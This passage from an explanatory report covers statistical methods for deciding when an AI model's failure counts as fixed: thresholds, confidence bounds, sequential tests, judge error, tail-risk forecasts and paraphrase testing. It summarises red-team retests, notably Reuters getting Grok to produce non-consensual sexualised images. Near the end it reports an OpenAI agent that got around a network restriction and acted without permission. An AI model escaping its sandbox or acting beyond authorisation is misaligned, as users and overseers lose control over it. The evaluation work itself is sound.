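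Nobody can observe r directly. A tester has to draw prompts from the scope, run them, score the answers and count the failures. The criterion comes in three versions, depending on what the tester does with the count:

- **Measured rate:** the number of failures divided by the number of runs is below t.
- **Upper bound:** the *upper confidence bound*, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, is below t.
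- **Relative fall:** the failure rate has dropped by a stated factor, such as half, since before the change.

Suppose a tester asks a repaired model 300 dosage questions and gets 2 wrong doses, where the old model gave 6. The measured rate of 0.67% is below a threshold t of 1%. The 95% upper bound is 2.1%, so the failure is still open if that bound must be below t. The measured rate fell by two-thirds, which would meet a promise to halve it, although counts as small as 6 and 2 can easily differ by chance.

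### Who has to prove what

The versions give different verdicts mainly when there is little evidence. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothesis test that assumes the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerated level. The model passes only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption. The test limits the chance of passing an unreliable model, usually to 5%, but it can also fail a reliable one.

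A company could instead call a failure fixed unless tests prove that its rate is above t. This is a much weaker standard than requiring proof that the rate is below t. Suppose t is 1% and the company sees one failure in 20 runs, a measured rate of 5%. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail at least once in 20 runs 18% of the time, so this result doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%, and the company can still call the failure fixed. Under this rule, the company is more likely to keep the "fixed" label if it tests less. If it must instead show that the upper bound on the rate is below t, it gains by testing more, which is a good reason to require that proof.

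The cost falls on good repairs that had too few runs. This is how each version treats a model after 300 runs, with t at 1%:

| True failure rate | Chance that the measured rate is below 1% | Chance that the 95% upper bound is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 22% |
| 1% | 42% | 5% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.2% |

Comparing the measured rate with the threshold passes a model whose true rate equals the threshold 42% of the time. Requiring the upper bound to be below the threshold rejects 78% of models whose true rate is half the threshold. With about 2,000 runs, such a model would have an 80% chance of passing. At the prices Broadwater reported for short safety prompts, 2,000 runs cost about 17 cents, so cost is a weak objection for simple questions, but a stronger one when a doctor has to read every answer or each run is a long task.

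### The rule of three

A tester who sees no failures at all still needs an upper bound, and it is easy to derive. As with reruns of a single prompt, n independent runs all give good answers with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is now the failure rate over the scope. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would be only 5% likely:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is roughly 3/n.

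| Runs, with no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries. Depending on the study, the results were compatible with such injuries in 4 of every 1,000 operations or in 12 of every 100. A developer who reports 20 clean runs has about as little evidence as the smallest of these studies.

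The error bars that AI researchers most often use are unreliable when failures are rare. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper, recommends a standard formula for pass-or-fail scores, in which the uncertainty is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s measured on n questions. If the model never fails during the test, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, as if the test had proved that it never will. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects to using the formula on small tests, partly because of this. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Miller's formula assumes a large number of questions, so the dispute is about how large. But a test for rare failures can have thousands of runs and still produce only one or two failures, too few for the formula to be reliable.

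Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. They consider the exact method, used for the table above, too cautious. The choice barely matters when a test finds no failures. After 300 good answers, their Bayesian method, which initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, also gives an upper bound of 1.0%.

Statistics software may report a higher upper limit than the rule of three. A "95% interval" normally leaves out 2.5% at each end, but with zero failures there is no lower end, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For 300 clean runs, that limit is 1.2%. A company that promises "below 1% with 95% confidence" should say which limit it means, because the 97.5% limit requires 368 clean runs instead of 299.

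A test can continue after a failure, but it then needs more runs. To keep the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the 3/n shortcut partly because it doesn't cover tests with failures. The paper also points out that the rule is conservative, and becomes more so when people combine several bounds. Suppose a developer splits dosage questions into ten equally common types and completes 300 runs of each type with no failures. Each type has an upper bound of 1%, so averaging the ten bounds gives 1% overall, while treating the results as one test of 3,000 runs gives 0.1%.

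*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an upper bound, because it is cautious, can lead to bad decisions. If a company multiplies the 1% bound by a million requests and plans for 10,000 wrong doses, it has planned for something close to the worst case, and it may spend money on this failure that would have done more good elsewhere. The paper prefers to start from what people already know. A developer who saw the model fail 5% of the time last week, and has since changed one sentence of its instructions, has reason to be more suspicious of a clean test than the rule of three allows for. But the developer and the person who reported the failure may start from different beliefs, and the developer has an interest in the answer. For a public claim, a bound that anyone can recompute from two numbers seems better.

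All of these figures assume that the runs are independent draws from the scope. If a tester runs ten dosage prompts 30 times each, the 300 results are good evidence about those ten prompts but much weaker evidence about the thousands of other ways to ask. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never fails, 300 clean runs give only as much evidence as ten independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. Miller found the same problem in ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the error bars were about three times as wide once the calculation allowed for related questions. Narrowing them to their original width would take about nine times as many questions.

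### How many runs it takes to see an improvement

A relative fall needs two measurements, before and after, and each has its own error. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For single runs on separately drawn prompts, it reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the failure rates before and after the change. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,700 runs on each model.

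| Failure rate halves from | to | Runs needed on each model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | about 80 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

Each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, the test needs roughly ten times as many runs. Larger improvements take far fewer runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1,100 runs before the fix and another 1,100 after it. Using the same prompts before and after also helps, because it cancels some of the chance variation in which prompts the tester drew.

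These figures are for detecting any fall in the failure rate. Showing that the rate has at least halved is harder. Suppose a model fails 40 times in 1,000 runs before a change and 15 times in 1,000 afterwards. The measured rate has fallen by 62%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 33% to 79%, so the data do not yet show that the rate has at least halved.

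A relative threshold, which compares the new failure rate with the old one, helps a developer tell whether a change had any effect. It is less useful to the public, since a rate can fall tenfold and still be too high. It also requires fresh runs of the old model, because the runs that exposed the failure tend to overstate the old rate, an example of regression to the mean.

### The Reuters retest of Grok

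In January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X announced restrictions on Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, after Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another in clothes, telling it in made-up stories that the person pictured had not consented. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the fullest account of the numbers.

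Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). On 27 and 28 January, after Reuters asked the companies for comment, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change in policy or randomness. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed.

By any sensible threshold, Grok was not fixed. The 95% Wilson interval for the second batch runs from 53% to 80%, so even at the lower end Grok complied more than half the time. It is less clear whether Grok had improved. The interval for the first batch, 70% to 90%, overlaps with the second. If nothing had changed between the batches, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 10% of the time (two-sided p = 0.10). Fisher's exact test, which Bowyer and colleagues describe as overly conservative, gives about 0.15.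 By the usual 5% standard, Reuters was right not to claim an improvement.

The failure rate may still have fallen. With the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, the probability that the second rate was lower than the first is about 95%. The test was too small to reliably detect a fall of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%, Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each batch. With 55 and 43, its chance was a little under 40%.

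The calculation also assumes that the two batches were alike, and they may not have been. In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. The published account does not include these counts for the second batch. If the second batch contained more of the cruelest requests, and Grok refused those more often, the rate would have fallen without any change to Grok. The images also came from nine people and their photographs, so the prompts were related and these intervals are probably too narrow.

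The results were also hard to score. Across the two batches, 24 prompts did not produce the requested image, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. At other times it gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. A refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked, but an error message might only mean that the service was busy, in which case the same request could succeed an hour later.

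Reuters also tried identical or near-identical prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all of them declined. The published account doesn't give the number of prompts. If each chatbot had received 55 and declined them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.3%. That is far below Grok's rate, but it wouldn't prove that the chatbot never complies.

### A scorer that makes mistakes

Reuters' reporters could look at each picture and see what Grok had done. A test with thousands of runs usually relies on another AI model as the judge, and the judge's mistakes go straight into the measured rate. Feng and colleagues express this with two numbers: f, the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags, and c, the share of real failures that it catches. The rate the tester can expect to measure is:

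measured rate = f + (c − f) × r

If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers, a perfect model (r = 0) will have a measured failure rate of about 0.5%, which is the scorer's floor. A long test will not show a rate below 0.1%, however well the developer repairs the model, and a company that has promised such a rate could spend months chasing false flags. A judge that misses failures causes the opposite error. If it catches 76% of them and never flags a good answer, a true rate of 1% is measured as 0.76%, and the model passes a 1% threshold it hasn't met.

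Feng and colleagues correct for this by moving the threshold. People label a small set of answers, and the tester compares those labels with the judge's to estimate f and c. The formula converts the tolerated failure rate into the corresponding measured rate, which the tester then lowers to allow for the uncertainty in f and c. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, the method kept wrongful passes at about 5%. It approved more good models than a test using only the human labels when the judge was accurate, but could do worse when the judge was poor.

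The correction works poorly when the threshold is very low. Suppose the tolerated rate is 0.1%, f is 0.5% and c is 90%. A model at the tolerated rate would have a measured rate of 0.59%, compared with 0.50% for a perfect model. Even with f and c known exactly, telling the two apart takes about 43,000 judged answers. If the developer has estimated f from 1,000 hand-checked good answers, the extra allowance for uncertainty lowers the cut-off to about 0.22%, and the perfect model fails. Giving that model a reasonable chance of passing would take at least 17,000 hand-checked answers. It would be less work to read 3,000 answers directly and apply the rule of three. Feng and colleagues used a tolerance of 25% in their simulations, and they warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

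It takes less work for a person to read only the answers that the judge flags. The judge would flag about 15 of 3,000 answers from a perfect model, and the person would clear them all. The person would not see the failures that the judge misses, but if the judge catches 90% of failures, the upper bound after a clean test rises only from 0.10% to about 0.11%. This assumes that the 90% figure also holds for the particular failure being tested.

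### Stopping at a good moment

The bounds so far assume that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. Testers often don't, because each run costs money and it is tempting to stop after a good result. Under the measured-rate version, a tester who checks after every run can stop after the first run if its answer is good, with a measured failure rate of 0%.

The upper bound is harder to exploit, but extending a test after a failure can still undermine it. Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, hoping for no failures. When one appears, the tester extends the test to 473 runs, then to 628 and then to 773, applying the ordinary 95% bound each time. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% would pass at one of these four points about 11% of the time, more than double the 5% risk the tester assumes.

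*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research, proposes group sequential testing, a method long used in medical trials. The tester decides in advance how many times to look at the results and requires stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need. With five looks and the ordinary 5% standard each time, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. The Pocock method, which the paper uses, brings it back to 5% by requiring a p-value of about 0.016 at every look. One of the paper's stopping rules ends the test as soon as the tester can be confident that the model is above or below a threshold, which avoids wasting runs on an obviously good or bad model.

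In experiments on 206 models that handle both images and text, stopping the test once the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. That margin is too wide to show whether a failure rate is below 1%, and the method relies on an approximation that works badly when a test produces only one or two failures.

Other methods let the tester look after every run, with no schedule. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, uses a running score called an e-process. The result stays valid even if the tester stops because the money ran out or, in the paper's words, "the run looked done". A simple version for a 1% threshold works as follows:

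1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each good answer, multiply the score by 1.008.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.2.
4. Declare the failure fixed if the score reaches 20.

The multipliers compare how well each result fits a failure rate of 0.2% with how well it fits 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the tester continues. A test with no failures passes after 373 runs, and a test with one failure passes after 574. When the number of runs is fixed in advance, the same results require 299 and 473 runs. A model with a true rate of 0.2% would pass after about 620 runs on average. At a true rate of 0.5%, the score would barely grow on average, so the tester should choose multipliers that suit the expected rate.

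The choice of method matters a lot when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling answers until a confidence bound falls wholly below or above the tolerated rate. The bound is meant to hold whenever sampling stops. Its formula does not account for how little results vary when almost every answer is good, so it would require about 32,000 runs without a failure for a 1% threshold and 95% confidence.

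No sequential test protects against the false passes that come from trying many repairs. If a developer builds ten new versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each one properly with 299 runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer would release that version as fixed. Testing it again with fresh runs would catch most of these mistakes.

### What an average can hide

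The case for a threshold is that it describes what users as a whole will experience and that more testing can support or refute it. If the company reports the count behind a failure rate, such as "4 failures in 3,000 runs", readers can also calculate the bound themselves, as long as the company publishes the scope, the scorer and its rule for when to stop testing.

The objection to this definition is that r is an average. The dosage change, which left r at 1.4%, would be a threshold fix with t at 2%, although the reported prompt still fails 4% of the time. The company could respond by requiring every prompt in the scope to pass separately, but that is much harder. If each of the ten prompts failed only once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the company's 1% standard, the chance that all ten would get through 299 runs each without a failure is about 5%, so the company would nearly always find something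 still to fix.

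## Rare failures, large numbers of users and repeated attempts

A 1% failure rate can describe two different models. In one, every prompt in the scope fails 1% of the time. In the other, one prompt in a hundred always fails and the other 99 never do. Both fall below a 2% failure threshold, but they need different tests and repairs.

Suppose a tester can afford 300 runs.

| How the tester uses 300 runs | Chance of seeing a failure if every prompt fails 1% of the time | Chance if one prompt in 100 always fails |
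|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, run 300 times | 95% | 1% |
| 300 random prompts, run once each | 95% | 95% |

Running many prompts will find failures both in a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt and in a model that always fails on a few prompts. To tell which model they have, the tester has to rerun the prompts that failed. Nearly all of them will pass in the first model, and all of them will fail again in the second.

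When a few prompts cause all the failures, the developer can look for what they have in common, then train the model on similar examples or add a rule that catches them. When failures are spread evenly across prompts, there is no shared feature to target, but the developer can run each prompt three times and return the most common answer. If each run fails 1% of the time and the runs are independent, two or more of the three fail about 0.03% of the time. Voting doesn't help with a prompt that always fails, and it needs answers that software can easily compare, such as numbers.

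### Maths problems with one bad number

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that three small models' failures on school maths problems were heavily clustered. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with blanks and filled them in about 100,000 different ways. On a problem about counting a juggler's blue golf balls, GPT-OSS-20B, running with low reasoning effort, calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. About 82% of its failures on that problem involved the fraction 2/7. For each of the other two models, they also found a problem in which a single value accounted for more than 80% of the failures.

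These figures probably overstate how much failures would cluster for an ordinary user. Kim and colleagues ran each question up to 24 times and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong, which removes failures that come and go. The clustering became stronger as they increased the number of votes. They also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse, and did not test the largest models.

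Rare failures take fewer questions to measure when they cluster around particular values. Kim and colleagues first sample questions at random, then draw more of those containing values that have caused failures, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In most of their tests, this cut the number of questions needed by more than half, and in the best case by a factor of 156. It made almost no difference on a problem where one model failed 2.59% of the time, because those failures were more spread out. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers use the failure-prone values as training data to repair the weakness without retraining the model broadly.

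### From a rate to a number of failures

A failure rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 failures over a billion uses. Kim and colleagues make a similar conversion for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which avoided violations in 99.9441% of OpenAI's internal safety tests. The remaining 0.0559% would be 559 failures per million queries. This figure does not predict the failure rate in ordinary use, because safety tests usually contain far more risky prompts than people normally send.

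The expected number of failures depends on the number of uses within the scope. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion prompts a day and one in 10,000 asks about a medicine dose. That makes 100,000 dosage questions a day, so a failure rate of one in a million gives one wrong dose every ten days on average. Multiplying the rate by all billion prompts would overestimate the number of wrong doses by a factor of 10,000.

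By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At the prices Broadwater reported for short prompts, the runs would cost about $250. It is harder to find 3 million prompts that resemble what users will send and to score the answers. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers would produce 15,000 false alarms for people to review.

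### When the same person keeps trying

A user who wants a harmful answer can ask again after a refusal. The formula for passing every rerun also gives the chance of at least one failure in k independent tries:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model fails on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in 10 attempts and, as in AI Village's example, 63% in 100. One bad answer is enough for someone seeking dangerous instructions. Retrying is less of a problem with ordinary mistakes, because a person who asks again what dose to take will probably get the right answer, although they may not know that the first one was wrong.

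The formula applies to one prompt. Across many prompts, the chance of at least one failure depends on how p varies between them. If one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, repeating a randomly chosen prompt 100 times still produces a failure only 1% of the time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) give a general theory of this in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. With repeated attempts, the chance of at least one failure approaches 1 slowly if some prompts are almost perfectly safe, and much faster if even the safest prompts have some chance of failing.

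In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. They took one answer per question at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five.

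An AI judge scored the answers, and over 10,000 runs even a very accurate judge can give misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a question that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's error rate was well below that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Running every question 10,000 times is slow, so Angell and colleagues also developed a faster method. They alter a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. A harmful answer that the copy is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs than full sampling and gave matching estimates. It requires access to the model's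 internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots.

To keep the chance of a failure below 1% for someone who tries 100 times, a developer needs the failure rate per attempt, p, to be below about 0.01%. If the developer blocks accounts after 10 suspicious requests, p can be ten times higher, provided that people can't open new accounts.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even a test with millions of prompts can miss failures that appear once a model has many users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion real uses would include about a hundred.

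Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the same source as the prompts that users will send.
2. Estimate p for each one, either by running it many times or by calculating the chance that the model writes a particular bad answer.
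3. Keep the ten prompts with the highest p. The highest of 1,000 stands for roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt, and the tenth highest for a one-in-100 prompt.
4. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare the prompts are.
5. Fit a straight line, extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

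Suppose the tenth-highest p is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. Their natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, so making the prompt ten times rarer moved the logarithm a third of the way to zero. If that continues, the logarithm is about −3.1 for a one-in-10,000 prompt and −2.0 for a one-in-100,000 prompt, so p is about 4.6% and 13%. A company expecting 100,000 such prompts should therefore expect the worst of them to fail about 13% of the time, although no prompt in its test failed more than 1% of the time.

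The same line also gives forecasts of the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one failure when people run n different prompts once each. That chance is 1 minus the product of the n values of (1 − p). Jones and colleagues found that it can be high even when no single prompt fails often.

They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute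 error was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues ran prompts repeatedly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched the answers for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

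### Where the forecasts break down

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers can easily break that assumption by changing their approach. It also assumes that the linear trend continues far beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it on at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled, while popular chatbots handle billions.

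Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecasts were too low on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that each reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the worst prompt had a higher chance than forecast. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. The likely causes are that the curve bends upwards or that the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt that causes failures especially often. A better formula can't help if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

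They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, which they built so that the original forecasts would usually be too low, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial systems have. They also note that ordinary safety training can lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the shape of the curve, so a developer could make a model safer and still have a forecast that is too low.

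Angell and colleagues replaced the single-sentence measure with estimates of how often a model gives any harmful answer. They used 30% of a set of reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the set at random, so many of the "unseen" questions were probably rewordings of questions in the 30%.

OpenAI's approach avoids guessing what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how researchers take real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. The developer can then state expected failure rates before release and compare them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced in June that the company had begun using the method in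 its safety reviews. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. But a failure can become less common and still exceed a given threshold, and the method can't measure failures too rare to appear in the replayed conversations.

### How low is low enough

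One position is that the more harm a failure does, the lower its acceptable rate should be. A wrong film date once in 200 answers is a nuisance, but a wrong medicine dose at that rate is dangerous. Tests would then have to measure how harmful the wrong answers are as well as how often they occur.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that an answer reaches a given severity. Their software keeps the prompts with the worst results and generates similar ones, repeating this at higher severity levels. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, and 10% of those at each level reach the next, the chance of reaching the third is 0.1%. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated the chance that models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long answers. Because a mathematical procedure generates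 the prompts, they warn that the results don't show how often users would encounter the problem. Length is also much easier to score than harm. Two doctors might disagree about how dangerous a wrong dose is, and the danger depends on who takes it.

Another position bases the threshold on the total number of failures that society can tolerate. If a company accepts ten wrong doses a year and expects 36.5 million dosage questions, its threshold is about one failure in 3.7 million answers. This rule forces a company to improve its model as it gains users. But a small company could call the same model fixed when a large one couldn't, even though each user faces the same risk. This objection is strong when a wrong answer harms the person who asked, but weaker when the model helps with a weapon, because the danger to everyone else depends on how many people get that help.

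For some harms, the only acceptable number of failures may be zero. Jones and colleagues note that even one failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. But no test can bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to zero, so a company that promised zero failures could never prove that it had kept that promise. A model that refused every request might come close to zero, but nobody would use it.

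A zero threshold can still work as a rule for responding to failures. The company would investigate every confirmed case and never close a report because the measured rate is low. The company can also limit what the software around the model allows. If an AI agent has no access to a bank account, it can't send money from that account, whatever text the model writes. Such limits need testing too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline but got around a network restriction in September 2026 and reached a public chatbot.

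### The bar for GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Her statement implies some kind of threshold, but the press accounts give neither the threshold nor the model's failure rate. Mint reported that the model "occasionally" went ahead without asking permission, which could mean one task in 20 or one in 10,000.

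Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model had become worse at staying within users' limits, so OpenAI may have judged it partly against its predecessor. The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain described this as a trade-off, since an agent that keeps working around obstacles is more likely to take unauthorised actions. A very low threshold for such actions could therefore leave users with an agent that stops too often.

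OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep improving the underlying model. If it later releases a repaired version, outsiders will need to know the failure rate and OpenAI's standard before and after the repair to tell whether the model improved or the company relaxed its standard.

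## Fixed when paraphrases no longer trigger it

A repair that stops the reported prompt from failing may leave every other way of asking untouched, as the British Liver Trust feared when Google removed its summaries for two liver searches. A low failure rate over a broad scope has the opposite weakness, because it can hide one way of asking that still fails often. A *paraphrase fix* tests the prompts around the original report. It means that rewordings and variants of the reported prompt, which played no part in making the repair, no longer trigger the failure. A tester can check this as follows:

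1. Before the repair, choose a generator, which is the person or model that will write the variants, and write down its instructions.
2. Draw the variants and discard any that no longer ask the same thing, without looking at how the model answers them.
3. Keep the remaining *held-out variants* away from the people and the process making the repair.
4. Run the repaired model on every variant a stated number of times and score the answers.
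5. Call the failure fixed if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate over the variants is below a threshold t.

The last step is a threshold fix that covers the neighbourhood of the reported prompt, so a developer who claims a paraphrase fix has to state both the threshold and the neighbourhood.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows how to describe a paraphrase generator. The paper studies what models would save first when two things are at risk, such as a dog and a watercolour left out in the rain. To check whether the results depended on exact wording, it used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite each of 285 prompts once at temperature 0.4, kept 262 of the rewrites, and ran each one four times. It claims only that its results hold for this kind of rewrite, not for rewording in general.

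It is easy to forget to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. A rewrite that turns 20 kilograms into 20 pounds, or drops the word "child", is a different dosage question with a different right answer. Choosing variants after seeing the results is a worse mistake. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), which tested small models on routine jobs, each worded four ways, notes that picking the best wording afterwards would measure "our prompt search, not the model". Similarly, someone who writes 50 variants and reports only the ten that passed can make almost any repair look good.

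### How wide the neighbourhood is

Variants can differ from the original a little or a lot. For the dosage question, the neighbourhood could grow like this:

| Kind of variant | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Light rewording | Different word order, a spelling mistake, no question mark |
| Translation | The same question in Spanish |
| New format | The question as a row in a table or a multiple-choice item |
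| Longer conversation | The question after ten messages about a child's fever |
| Same aim by another route | A request to write a medicine schedule for a babysitter |

Passing one kind of variant is weak evidence of passing the others. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model's answers can be stable when the words change but unstable when the order of the answer options changes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, a model that screens requests for another model, and found that it blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe requests but did much worse on the same requests in forms that its training had not covered. Developers should therefore report a separate result for each kind of variant, because an average could hide a complete failure on one.

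Even light rewording can change whether an unrepaired model fails. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 cases in which an open model had given a usable answer to a harmful request. For each request, another model wrote 19 variants, of which ten were paraphrases, two were translations and seven changed only punctuation, capitalization, spelling or grammar. Four unrepaired models then refused between 18% and 40% of the originals and variants combined, even though the originals had been chosen because these models answered them.

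This is regression to the mean again, so the developer also needs to run the variants on the old model. If the repaired model refuses 40% of them, the repair may have done nothing, because the old model may have refused just as many.

### Where the same failure ends

Suppose a developer repairs the English dosage question, and a month later the model puts a wrong dose in a babysitter's medicine schedule. The company could record this as a recurrence of the old failure or as a new one, and that choice would greatly change its record of fixes.

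The main argument for a narrow boundary is that the developer can finish the fix. A team can test a list of rewordings and translations in an afternoon. A report that also covers "the same aim by another route" includes routes nobody has thought of yet, so it might stay open for as long as people use the model. A wide boundary can also group unrelated faults. The model might have misread the child's weight in the original question but added up the doses wrongly in the schedule, and repairing one fault would not help with the other.

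The argument for a wide boundary is based on harm. If a parent gives a child the wrong dose because of a model's answer, the harm is the same however the question was worded. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will keep rewording the request, so a fix that covers only close variants delays that person by only a few minutes. A narrow boundary also lets a company close ten reports about ten wordings of one problem and count ten successes.

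Drawing the boundary by cause would be better when the cause can be found. At DEF CON, the panel traced many reports to one setting in the link between OLMo and its filter, so it makes sense to treat those reports as one failure. But developers rarely find such a clear cause inside a language model, and outsiders cannot look for one. A rough substitute is to make a repair from some of the variants and test it on the rest. If it works there too, the variants probably have something in common. The result depends on the repair, because a filter that looks for particular phrases will catch fewer rewordings than a retrained model. Two prompts could therefore count as one failure under one repair and as two under another.

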